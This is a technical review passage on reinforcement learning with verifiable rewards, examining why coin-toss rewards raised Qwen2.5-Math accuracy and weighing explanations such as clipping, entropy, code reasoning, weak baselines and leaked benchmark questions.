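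Symmetric noise in the parameters can change average behaviour. In the one-parameter model used earlier, where $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, a prompt with a pass rate of 90% has $z=2.20$. If noise moves $z$ up or down by 1 with equal probability, the pass rate becomes 96% or 77%, an average of 86%. A prompt at 10% would rise to an average of 14%. Mao and colleagues show more generally that, for a small plain gradient step of size $\eta$, the average change in a smooth measure of behaviour is proportional to $\eta^2$ and depends on the measure's curvature and the gradient noise. The flat average curve that Oertell and colleagues expect is therefore a good approximation for small steps, but it is not guaranteed over a long run.

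A single run is weak evidence about any of this, because the random seed alone can determine whether accuracy rises a lot or barely at all. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the same checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 on arithmetic problems with eight random seeds. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 26.8 points. Four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged below 20%.

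Eight seeds are still few. If none of eight runs shows a large gain, the 95% interval for the true rate of such gains extends to 37%. If final accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, reducing the standard error of the mean to 2.5 points requires 64 runs.

Reporting only the best run overstates the typical result. For normally distributed results, the best of eight runs is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 32 is 2.1 above. Choosing that run by accuracy also uses the correct answers, which the random reward had kept out of training.

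### Yoked rewards

A coin-toss reward carries no information about correctness, and its success rate also stays at 50%, whereas the success rate under a correctness reward rises as the model learns. At a success rate of 90%, about 43% of groups of eight give no update, compared with 0.8% for a fair coin.

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, uses a *yoked* design from animal research to match rewards between two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B. Each copy plays a game in which it answers A or B twice. The first copy has a 90% chance of a reward after the sequence "B, then A" and a 10% chance after any other. The second receives the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answers. Both copies therefore have the same number of rewards, the same timing and the same share of batches whose rewards are all equal. The second copy's answers do not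 influence its rewards, so by the earlier proof its reward gradient still averages zero.

In this design, the two copies in a pair train on different answers. The first copies gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and their twins in 634. The twins also still had something to learn from, because both copies received a small penalty for starting with B. A second experiment removed both problems. Each pair trained on identical answers, written in advance, with two rewards in every batch of eight and no penalty. One copy was rewarded for the two plays with "B, then A", and the other for two plays chosen without regard to the answers.

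Schulz measured how fast the copies later learned a new task. In the second experiment, the copies whose rewards followed their answers gained 8.67 percentage points more than their twins early in that task and were ahead in all 16 pairs. In the first experiment, the yoked copies learned about as fast as copies with no reward training, with a difference of 0.56 points (95% interval −0.22 to 1.50). Schulz used small models and trained only some of their parameters, on toy games.

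In RLVR, yoking by prompt would give the second model as many rewards on each problem as the first model earned. Easy and hard prompts would then produce groups without an update as often as they usually do, which coin-toss rewards cannot reproduce. On average, yoking would still not reveal the effect of either division.

### Matching the reward to the suspected bias

A test that keeps GRPO's baseline can detect length division only if the reward depends on the response. One option is the inverted reward that *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With this reward, length division should lengthen right answers and shorten wrong ones while the model still gives both. Updates that make the end token less likely could have a similar effect, so the test also needs a run without length division.

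In this table, "one update" means that all probability ratios equal one.

| Reward | Setting | Average reward gradient | What the run can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Group-mean baseline | Exactly zero in every batch | KL penalty, weight decay, leftover momentum, coding errors |
| Constant | No baseline, equal weights | Zero under full sampling | Effects of top-p sampling |
| Constant | No baseline, length division | $c\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[1/\lvert y\rvert]$ | Length division |
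| Random | Group-mean baseline, one update | Zero | Effects of noise and AdamW, but neither division |
| Random | Group-mean baseline, several updates | Generally not zero | Clipping and reuse of responses |
| Random | No baseline, length division | $\gamma\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[1/\lvert y\rvert]$ | Length division |
| Yoked | Group-mean baseline, one update | Zero | Effects of linking rewards to answers, with the rewards matched |
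| Inverted correctness | GRPO with and without length division | Favours wrong answers | Length division, if right answers grow longer only with it |
| Bonus for differing from the group | Group-mean baseline | Depends on group size | Distortion from the group mean and from standard-deviation division |

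## Random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-toss rewards raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 percentage points, although such rewards should leave accuracy roughly flat on average. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

### Five rewards

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a public mathematics dataset. For each batch, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems, and GRPO split these 1,024 responses into eight updates. Every reward was 1 or 0. The runs lasted 300 steps and used standard-deviation division and no KL penalty. The model started at 49.4%.

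| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Accuracy after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer is correct | 78.5% | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 76.5% | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | it matches a most common answer that is wrong | 73.5% | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 70.8% | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | 63.2% | +13.8 |

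Only the coin-flip reward carries no information about the response. The format reward favours answers that a program can read, and so does the incorrect-label reward, because a response without a readable answer can't match any label. Shao and colleagues add that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so rewarding a match may reward reasoning that is mostly sound. The incorrect-label run also used different training data from the other runs, because it included only problems where the majority answer was wrong.

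GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so responses that the coin flip leaves unrewarded get a negative advantage. These are correct as often as the rewarded ones, so the fact that most rewarded responses are correct does not explain why random rewards work. However, the proof that the average update is zero does not cover these runs, because each batch gets eight updates and clipping can take effect from the second onwards.

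The order of the last two rewards depends on when training stops. At step 150, the format run had reached 71.4% and the random run 65.0%. By the end, the format run had fallen back and the random run had overtaken it. (The final scores are averages over ten steps, while those at step 150 come from single checkpoints.)

With 500 test questions, the standard error of a score is about two points, so the choice of questions does not explain the gain. Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Shao and colleagues do not report how many seeds they used for the main runs, and in Mao and colleagues' eight random-reward runs, only half the seeds produced a large gain. However, when Shao and colleagues later repeated the coin-toss training on Qwen with "multiple" seeds, the runs with ordinary GRPO improved consistently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found gains from random rewards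 on MATH500 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but not in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Rarer rewards and newer questions

Shao and colleagues gave random rewards with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points in each case, although some runs took longer. At a probability of 0.001, a batch of 1,024 responses contains about one reward on average, and 36% of batches contain none. Optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel the size of the gradient, which may explain how so few rewards could change the model so much, but not why the model moved towards right answers.

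When the probability of reward was zero, nothing changed, as expected for a constant reward. This run also shows that repeated testing did not raise scores.

Shao and colleagues also tested the models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), averaging accuracy over eight attempts at each question. On the 2024 questions, the 7B model gained 15.3 points from ground-truth rewards, 10.3 from the format reward, and 10.2 from both incorrect labels and random rewards. The results were different on the 2025 questions, which postdate the knowledge cutoff of every model in the study. Ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

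Some of these small changes may be noise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models repeatedly and found that scores from single evaluations had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on small benchmarks such as AIME. Averaging eight attempts would reduce this to roughly 2 to 5 points, so the data are compatible with random rewards producing no gain on the 2025 questions. Shao and colleagues suggest that those questions are further from what the model learned in pretraining, though leaked test questions could produce the same pattern.

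### Other models

The researchers repeated the experiment on eight more models. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0% on MATH500 and gained 15.5 points from the ground-truth reward. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, started at 36.8% and gained about seven points from each of the two informative rewards, ground truth and majority vote. The other rewards changed these two models' scores by between −11.5 and +0.4 points.

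The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B started at 41.6% on MATH500 and gained at least 13 points from every reward, including the coin-flip reward. Smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to improve only after about 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC.

Two other published training methods also worked on Qwen models and mostly failed on the rest. One rewards agreement with the majority answer on the test questions, and the other trains on a single example. A researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math can therefore see a large gain that has little to do with the reward. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including runs with uninformative rewards as controls.

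Later studies report that random rewards also improved some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains in Llama models, as well as in QwQ. The OLMo-2 runs of Mao and colleagues also improved on average, though on arithmetic rather than competition problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that the studies are hard to compare because they differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

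Mao and colleagues removed one of these differences by training two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored responses and random rewards. The outcomes still differed, so response quality cannot be the whole explanation. Something about the model being trained must also matter.

### Reasoning in unexecuted Python

To explain why Qwen2.5-Math responds so strongly, Shao and colleagues compared how the models write their answers. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH500 contained Python code, which the model could not run. When asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, added "output: 10.816653826391969" as if the program had been run, and gave the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. The invented output is correct to the last digit, but when the model converted 999 to base six in the same way, it got one digit wrong.

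The researchers call this *code reasoning*. They conjecture that the model saw many worked solutions with code in pretraining. They base this partly on the fact that the habit depends on wording. When they rephrased the base-six problem as a story about counting objects, the model solved it in words.

Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and responses without code 28.0%. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) During training, the share of responses with code rose to about 90% or more under the format, incorrect-label and random rewards. It climbed most slowly under random rewards but reached 95.6%. Under ground-truth rewards it rose and then declined, and under majority-vote rewards it was only 72% at step 150.

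This suggests that training on random rewards raised accuracy by making the better method more common. By a rough calculation, if every response had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of the actual 21.4-point gain. Either responses using the same method also became more accurate, or code works better than average on the questions that the model used to answer in words.

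The following counts for the random run at step 150 come from the percentages that Shao and colleagues report for the 500 test questions.

| How the model answered, before and after | Questions | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then code | 268 | 164 | 155 | −9 |
| Code, then words | 57 | 34 | 41 | +7 |
| Words, then code | 142 | 34 | 98 | +64 |
| Words, then words | 33 | 15 | 31 | +16 |
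| All | 500 | 247 | 325 | +78 |

Questions where the model switched from words to code account for 64 of the 78 extra right answers. Averaged over the rewards, such questions account for 58.3% of the gain. Accuracy fell slightly on questions where the model already used code, so random rewards did not make it better at code reasoning in general.

But a question's place in this table depends on what the model did after training, so the table cannot show that the switch caused the improvement. The switch also cannot explain the gain in the last group, where accuracy rose from 45% to 94% without any code, although this group is small. Before training, a program could not read the final answer in 21% of all the model's responses, so some of the gain in every group may come from better formatting.

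### Encouraging and suppressing code

Shao and colleagues then changed the habit directly, first by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The next table gives accuracy on MATH500 before and after this change, with no training in between.

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Overall | With the Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
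| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | – | 9.0% | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

The opening helped both mathematics models and hurt the other models in the table. However, it must change more than the amount of code. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its responses, with 39.9% accuracy. Using code in the remaining 7.8% should have lowered its overall accuracy by about two points, but the opening lowered it by 19. The claim that code is the worse method for OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo2-7B trained on example answers, is based on only ten responses without code, four of which were correct.

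In a second intervention, the researchers trained models with a reward of 1 for any response that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its responses. Both mathematics models gained at least as much accuracy from this training as from the opening sentence, while other models improved little.

The third intervention worked in the opposite direction. A response now earned its usual reward only if it did *not* contain "python".

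- With the format reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving.
- With incorrect labels, it gained as much as before on MATH500, and less than before on AMC and AIME.
- With ground truth, it still improved.

On OLMo2-7B-SFT, which the ordinary format and incorrect-label rewards had made worse, the restricted versions produced gains of 8.9 and 5.5 points.

These experiments show that encouraging code can raise the mathematics models' scores, but not that random rewards raised accuracy in this way. The incorrect-label run gained just as much on MATH500 when its reward also penalised code, so at least one reward that looks uninformative raises scores in some other way. Shao and colleagues report no such run for the random reward, and rewarding only responses without Python would make it no longer random. A better test would keep the random reward and stop the model from writing code during training.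 If accuracy still rose by 20 points, code could not be the main cause.

Repetition might also matter. The mathematics models tend to repeat themselves, but their responses with code often don't. When the researchers rewarded every response in which no string appeared more than ten times, both mathematics models improved on MATH500 and AMC, and the others did not. Code may therefore predict right answers partly because responses with code are less likely to be repetitive.

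Gains from uninformative rewards do not always involve code. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), such rewards improved a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though the model almost never wrote code before or after training.

In the paper's June 2025 abstract, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism behind the effect of random rewards to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they attributed the effect to GRPO's clipping, an explanation that other researchers dispute, and presented code reasoning as one example of a habit that clipping can amplify. They also added that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The reported gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points stayed the same.

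### The score before training

All these gains start from 49.4%, a low score for this model. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five different prompts.

| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH500 | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt used by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
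| Prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| A paragraph of Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Prompting with meaningless Latin raised the score by 19.4 points, more than the Python opening did and nearly as much as 300 steps of random rewards. An increase in readable answers explains only part of this gain, because "Math Problem:" made fewer answers readable and still raised accuracy. The default and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts contain the same instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box, but the default places it in the system message, before the conversation, and SimpleRL-Zoo places it after the question. The scores with these two prompts differ by 13.8 points, the same as the gain from training on the format reward.

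Liu and colleagues had found the same sensitivity three months earlier, when this model scored 69.0% on the questions alone and 61.6% with four worked examples in the prompt.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, with Qwen's official results and standardised evaluations. In most of the papers the starting scores were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored below a properly tested untrained one. Graphcore Research's blog summary, *Spurious Rewards*, cites 64.3% as the disputed alternative to the starting score of 49.4%. The choice of starting score changes how the rewards compare.

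| Reward | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% | Gain from 69.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 29.1 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| Incorrect label | 24.1 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Format | 13.8 | −1.1 | −5.8 |

Measured from a baseline of 49.4%, training with random rewards produces 74% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. That share falls to 46% from a baseline of 64.3%, and to 19% from 69.0%. The 7.7-point gap between the two trained models is the same for every baseline, so it is a safer measure of what rewarding correct answers adds.

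The last two columns somewhat favor the untrained model, because it gets a better prompt while the trained model keeps the default. Shao and colleagues therefore also trained the model with each of the five prompts. With the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts, the runs ended at similar accuracies despite different starting scores. The same training looks more effective when the prompt is poor, and a better prompt can produce much of the gain seen under the default prompt without any training.

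However, the model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 70.8% with the same test prompt before and after training, so a better starting score does not explain the effect of the coin-flip reward. The reward carried no information, yet it changed how the model answered, whether or not the model became better at mathematics.

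## Whether clipping explains the random-reward gains

In the Qwen2.5-Math runs, each response was used in only one of the eight updates made from its batch, so the reward gradient averaged to zero unless clipping changed it. Shao and colleagues therefore suspected that clipping caused the 21-point gain. Other groups have since run similar experiments with and without clipping, and their results conflict.

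### Limits in proportion to probability

Clipping sets its limits as a percentage of a token's old probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.8 can rise by 0.16 before clipping stops the increase, while a token at 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. The DAPO paper had already argued that this holds back unlikely tokens when the reward is correctness. Shao and colleagues extend the argument to random rewards. They argue that if clipping holds back unlikely tokens, training should strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python, and its answers were right more often when it did. Training could not strengthen this habit in a Llama model that never writes code.

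These limits alone do not imply that likely tokens will grow. They reset with each batch, so a token with probability 0.01 that rose by 20% every time would reach 0.79 after 24 batches. Random rewards also push a token down as often as up, so likely tokens would grow only if something else pushed them up on average. Shao and colleagues derive such a push from the rule that clipping pushes a token back once it has left the band between its limits. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never exceed, so clipping can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.02 can be pushed either way, down if it rises above 0.024 and up if it falls below 0.016.

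Oertell and colleagues tested the idea on a two-armed bandit, a problem with two actions, and gave both actions the same average reward. Plain REINFORCE didn't push the policy towards either action, but GRPO pushed it towards the one that was more likely at the start.

A calculation shows how clipping can produce this drift. Suppose action A has probability 0.8 at the start of a batch and action B has probability 0.2, and each advantage is +1 or −1 with equal chance. B leaves its band of 0.16 to 0.24 long before A leaves its band of 0.64 to 0.96. The table uses the logit of A, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is the model's only parameter.

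| | B rises to 0.24 | B falls to 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Change in the logit of A since the start | −0.23 | +0.27 |
| Updates that clipping removes | further increases in B | further decreases in B |
| Average push on the logit of A, just past the limit | +0.091 | −0.067 |

The push towards A is 36% stronger than the push towards B, and it starts after a smaller movement. A's probability should therefore rise over many batches. If both actions start at probability 0.5, the two pushes cancel by symmetry.

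Which habit will grow is harder to predict in a language model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate with code than without it, so strengthening its habit of writing code should not have helped, but it still gained from random rewards. Another habit, such as avoiding repetition, may have grown instead, but an explanation is difficult to refute if any habit can be used to support it.

### Training without clipping

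To test their explanation, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. In one, they deleted it from the loss. In the other two, they made only one update per batch of responses, so the probability ratios stayed at 1 and clipping never acted. They repeated each setting with several random seeds.

| Setting | Updates per batch | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 8 | Consistent gains |
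| Clipping deleted from the loss | 8 | No gain on average, but some runs reached high accuracy |
| 1,024 responses per update instead of 128 | 1 | Stable, no clear gain |
| 8 prompts per batch instead of 64 | 1 | Stable, no clear gain |

The average probability of the tokens in the model's responses rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. The share of responses that contained code also rose in the clipped run. These results support the idea that clipping strengthens behaviors the model already had.

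The one-update runs are a weak control because they trained the model less. The longest made 650 updates in 650 steps, as many as ordinary GRPO makes in 81 steps. Ordinary GRPO with random rewards was still improving after 150 steps.

Removing clipping from the loss keeps the number of updates the same but makes training unstable. Some runs without clipping still reached high accuracy, so clipping is not necessary for a large gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that noisy updates sometimes reinforce a useful pattern by chance. If so, clipping could still make such gains more common. Clipping also almost never took effect in the OLMo-2 runs of Mao and colleagues, yet half of those runs produced large gains.

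Oertell and colleagues compared four algorithms, RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using MATH problems. REBEL compares two responses to the same prompt and fits the change in their relative log-probability to the difference in their rewards. With RLOO and REBEL, accuracy rose when rewards were correct and stayed flat when they were random. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed accuracy considerably, and under GRPO it rose on one seed and fell on another.

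That pattern looks more like noise than a steady push towards a useful habit, which should raise accuracy on most seeds. The comparison also does not isolate clipping, because the algorithms differ in several other ways:

- RLOO uses no probability ratios and does not divide by the standard deviation.
- REBEL solves a regression problem instead of following a policy-gradient estimate.
- PPO has a learned value network.
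- Standard versions of PPO and GRPO estimate the KL divergence differently.

GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, which makes them larger. Unless the optimizer cancels this increase, GRPO will drift further than RLOO even without clipping. Adding clipping to RLOO, or removing only clipping from GRPO, would have better isolated the effect of clipping.

The results are also hard to compare with those of Shao and colleagues because Oertell and colleagues used a lower learning rate ($10^{-7}$ instead of $5\times10^{-7}$), smaller batches, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. The lower learning rate makes large changes in either direction less likely.

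### A bound on the clipping term

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They report using the same settings as Shao and colleagues except for the prompt, which told the model to put its final answer in a box. They say the earlier prompt lacked this instruction, although Shao and colleagues list it in their default system message.

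They also tightened the clipping limit from 20% to 15% and 10%, with six runs at each setting. Some runs failed to improve, but the successful ones ended at about 70% accuracy whatever the limit. With groups of eight instead of 16, most runs improved, though their accuracy fluctuated more.

Clipping was rare in these experiments. It acted on about 0.1% of tokens on average and never on more than 0.2%. To estimate its influence, Chen and colleagues compare the unclipped objective for a response with the correction that the upper limit makes:

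$$N=\sum_t\rho_tA,\qquad C=\sum_{t:\,\rho_t>1+\varepsilon}(1+\varepsilon-\rho_t)A.$$

They calculate that the average absolute value of $N$ is at least 17 times that of $C$ for groups of 16 responses, each 4,096 tokens long, and a clipping rate of 0.1%. They conclude that clipping gives the model no meaningful learning signal.

The bound compares sizes and ignores direction, so this conclusion does not follow from it. Under random rewards, the sign of $N$ is random, so its effects partly cancel over many updates, while a small push that always points the same way adds up. A steady push 17 times smaller than independent noise would have as large a total effect after about $17^2\approx290$ updates, and a 300-step run by Shao and colleagues makes 2,400 updates. This shows only that the bound does not rule out an effect from clipping, since the true ratio could be much larger than 17.

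The bound also depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the smallest probability of any token is one in a million, but if that minimum is one in ten million, the formula no longer gives a positive lower bound. It also uses AdamW's learning rate as the step size of a simplified update rule, although the two are on different scales.

The training runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation than the bound is. If accuracy rises as often without clipping as with it, something other than clipping must be causing the gains.

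### What clipping does to entropy

Researchers disagree much less about policy entropy. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy*, Park and colleagues use random rewards to separate the effects of the two clipping limits. With random rewards, clipping is the only first-order cause of a change in entropy.

Their result depends on the *heavy-head* assumption that one token has most of the probability at each position. The upper clipping limit then mostly stops unlikely tokens from becoming more probable, which lowers entropy. The lower limit mostly stops them from becoming less probable, which raises entropy. On grade-school math problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave one token a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training, and at 92% after 360 steps. A model with random initial weights has no dominant token, and random-reward training with clipping left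 its entropy roughly constant.

In random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over three seeds, tightening the upper clipping limit lowered entropy and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both limits at 20%, the upper one had more influence and entropy fell. The bandit calculation suggests this is because the push just past the upper limit is stronger and a token reaches that limit after a smaller relative change.

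Park and colleagues checked the result in a further experiment with correct rewards and AdamW. They made one update to Qwen2.5-3B, then copied the model, the optimizer's state and the order of the data. They ran the second update on four copies, changing only which limits were active.

| Effect on entropy, in thousandths | Other limit off | Other limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | +0.54 | +0.64 |
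| Upper limit | −1.57 | −1.48 |

Together, the two limits lowered entropy by 0.00094 in a single update. The copies were otherwise identical, so this is much stronger evidence that the limits caused the drop than a comparison of separate training runs would be.

Chen and colleagues also found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. They attribute the rise to a second-order effect of the noise. For a choice between two options, this effect lowers entropy on average when the likelier option has a probability below 0.824 and raises entropy when the probability is higher. For whole responses, they estimated that 358 of 500 training questions met the corresponding condition for a rise.

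These entropy results weaken the argument that clipping is too rare to affect accuracy. In the same runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, but that was enough to reverse whether entropy rose or fell.

### Whether lower entropy raises accuracy

Park and colleagues suggest that random rewards improve reasoning mainly by lowering entropy. A model that usually prefers a right answer can score higher by choosing that answer more consistently. By lowering entropy, clipping could therefore raise accuracy even though the reward carries no information.

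However, entropy also fell when Chen and colleagues trained Llama and OLMo models on random rewards. Shao and colleagues had found little or no gain in such models, so a fall in entropy is not enough to improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that it is not necessary either, because accuracy on MATH500 also rose in unclipped runs where entropy increased. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, clipping made the model more deterministic but did not reliably improve accuracy, since concentrating on a few responses helps only if they tend to be right.

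Park and colleagues found a related result with correct rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each clipping setting and sampled 32 responses to every problem in four mathematics benchmarks.

| Clipping | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 20% | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

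Removing the upper limit raised entropy and let the model solve more problems at least once, but average accuracy hardly changed. In a separate set of 15 clipping configurations, entropy was strongly associated with the share of problems solved at least once but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. These experiments used informative rewards, so they don't show what happens with random ones. Still, they give little reason to expect a 20-point gain from lower entropy alone.

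### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the strength of the starting model decides who benefits. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are right. With correct rewards, and without standard-deviation division, the right responses have a total advantage of

$$n\left(1-\frac nG\right).$$

A coin flip sometimes rewards wrong responses and leaves right ones unrewarded. Chen and colleagues define the *damage* as the total advantage (reward minus the group's average reward) that the right responses lose as a result. For a group of $G$ responses, $n$ of them right, the damage has mean $n(G-n)/G$ and variance $n(G-n)/(4G)$. The table applies these formulas to groups of 16.

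| Right responses | Their total advantage, correct rewards | Their average total, coin flips | Standard deviation, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |

When more than half of a model's responses are correct, the damage from random rewards shrinks as the model improves. Chen and colleagues also prove that a smaller share of that damage then comes from groups where rewarded wrong responses outnumber unrewarded right ones. They argue that stronger models are therefore more likely to improve under random rewards.

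The model helps explain why training fluctuates most when about half the responses are right, but not why accuracy should rise. The average damage exactly equals the advantage that correct rewards would have given, so no advantage remains on average at any level of accuracy. The damage is also the same for four right responses as for twelve, though the weaker language model is supposed to benefit less. In Mao and colleagues' experiment with stored responses, two checkpoints gained different amounts from the same responses and rewards, which is another problem for this explanation.

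In support of the prediction, Chen and colleagues found that the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much as the 7B model, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, did. They averaged the improvements over six runs. In one run without clipping, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 because of exploding gradients. The model also improved with clipping, so random-reward gains, with or without clipping, are not limited to Qwen models.

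On the harder AIME training problems, the Llama model and QwQ-32B improved early in training, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed little meaningful improvement after 20 passes through the data. This fits the idea that a model has to be strong relative to its training problems to improve.

A simpler explanation for the Llama gain, however, may be that training shortened the responses, so more of them finished within the experiment's 8,192-token limit. Models distilled from R1 can write more than that, as Fatemi and colleagues' model did on average when its answer was wrong. Comparing the share of unfinished responses before and after training would test this explanation.

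Strong models also do not always improve. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, barely improved with any reward, including rewards for correct answers. They suspect that its earlier training had already produced most of the possible improvement.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The papers agree that clipping changes entropy, and that with equal upper and lower limits it usually makes a pretrained language model more deterministic. But Shao and colleagues saw consistent accuracy gains with clipping and none on average without it, while Chen and colleagues often saw gains without clipping. Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation in the ICML 2026 version of their paper.

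Too few runs could account for part of the conflict. If final accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two six-run averages has a standard error of 11.5 points, so even a true difference of 20 points could go undetected. With 64 runs in each setting, the standard error falls to 3.5 points.

A decisive experiment would train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards in four settings, with both clipping limits, only the upper, only the lower, or neither. Every run would use the same code and prompt, make eight updates per batch and use each response once. The four settings would use the same set of random seeds, and researchers would choose the final training step in advance.

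If the runs with an upper limit gained more on average, clipping would be a cause of the improvement. If all four settings gained equally, the cause would have to be noise, the optimizer or the starting model instead. A fifth setting could remove clipping and add an entropy penalty that reproduces the fall in entropy seen with both limits. If accuracy then rose as much as in the clipped runs, lower entropy would be enough to explain the effect of clipping.

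The comparison should also count how many runs gain at least ten points. In Chen and colleagues' successful runs, stricter clipping reduced the variation between seeds without changing the final accuracy much. Clipping may therefore have more effect on how reliably a run improves than on how much it can improve.

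## Leaked questions or latent ability

Noise and clipping can both change a model, but that alone does not explain why the changes led Qwen models to right answers. The test questions and their answers may have been in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data, and random-reward training may have made the model recall them more often. Alternatively, the model may already have had a general ability that it used unreliably. Only a general ability can help with new questions, so researchers have tested random rewards on both old and new problems.

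### Completing truncated questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests for leaked questions by showing a model the first part of a benchmark question and letting it continue. A model that has never seen the question may guess the topic but will rarely guess the exact wording. The table shows how often two models reproduced the last 40% of a question word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
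|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The results fit those of Shao and colleagues, whose random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by about ten points on AIME 2024 but made little difference on AIME 2025.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH500 questions after seeing only 60% of the text. Llama3.1-8B did so for 2.4%, but it is a poor baseline because it solved only 1.6% of the complete questions. The instruction-tuned Llama solved 43.6% of the complete questions and 15.0% of the truncated ones, so a model can sometimes get the answer without the full question, though Qwen's rate is far higher.

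A low completion rate on this test does not prove that a model never saw the questions. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH500 questions, but the version with further training completed 7.4%, and that training presumably did not erase every trace of them.

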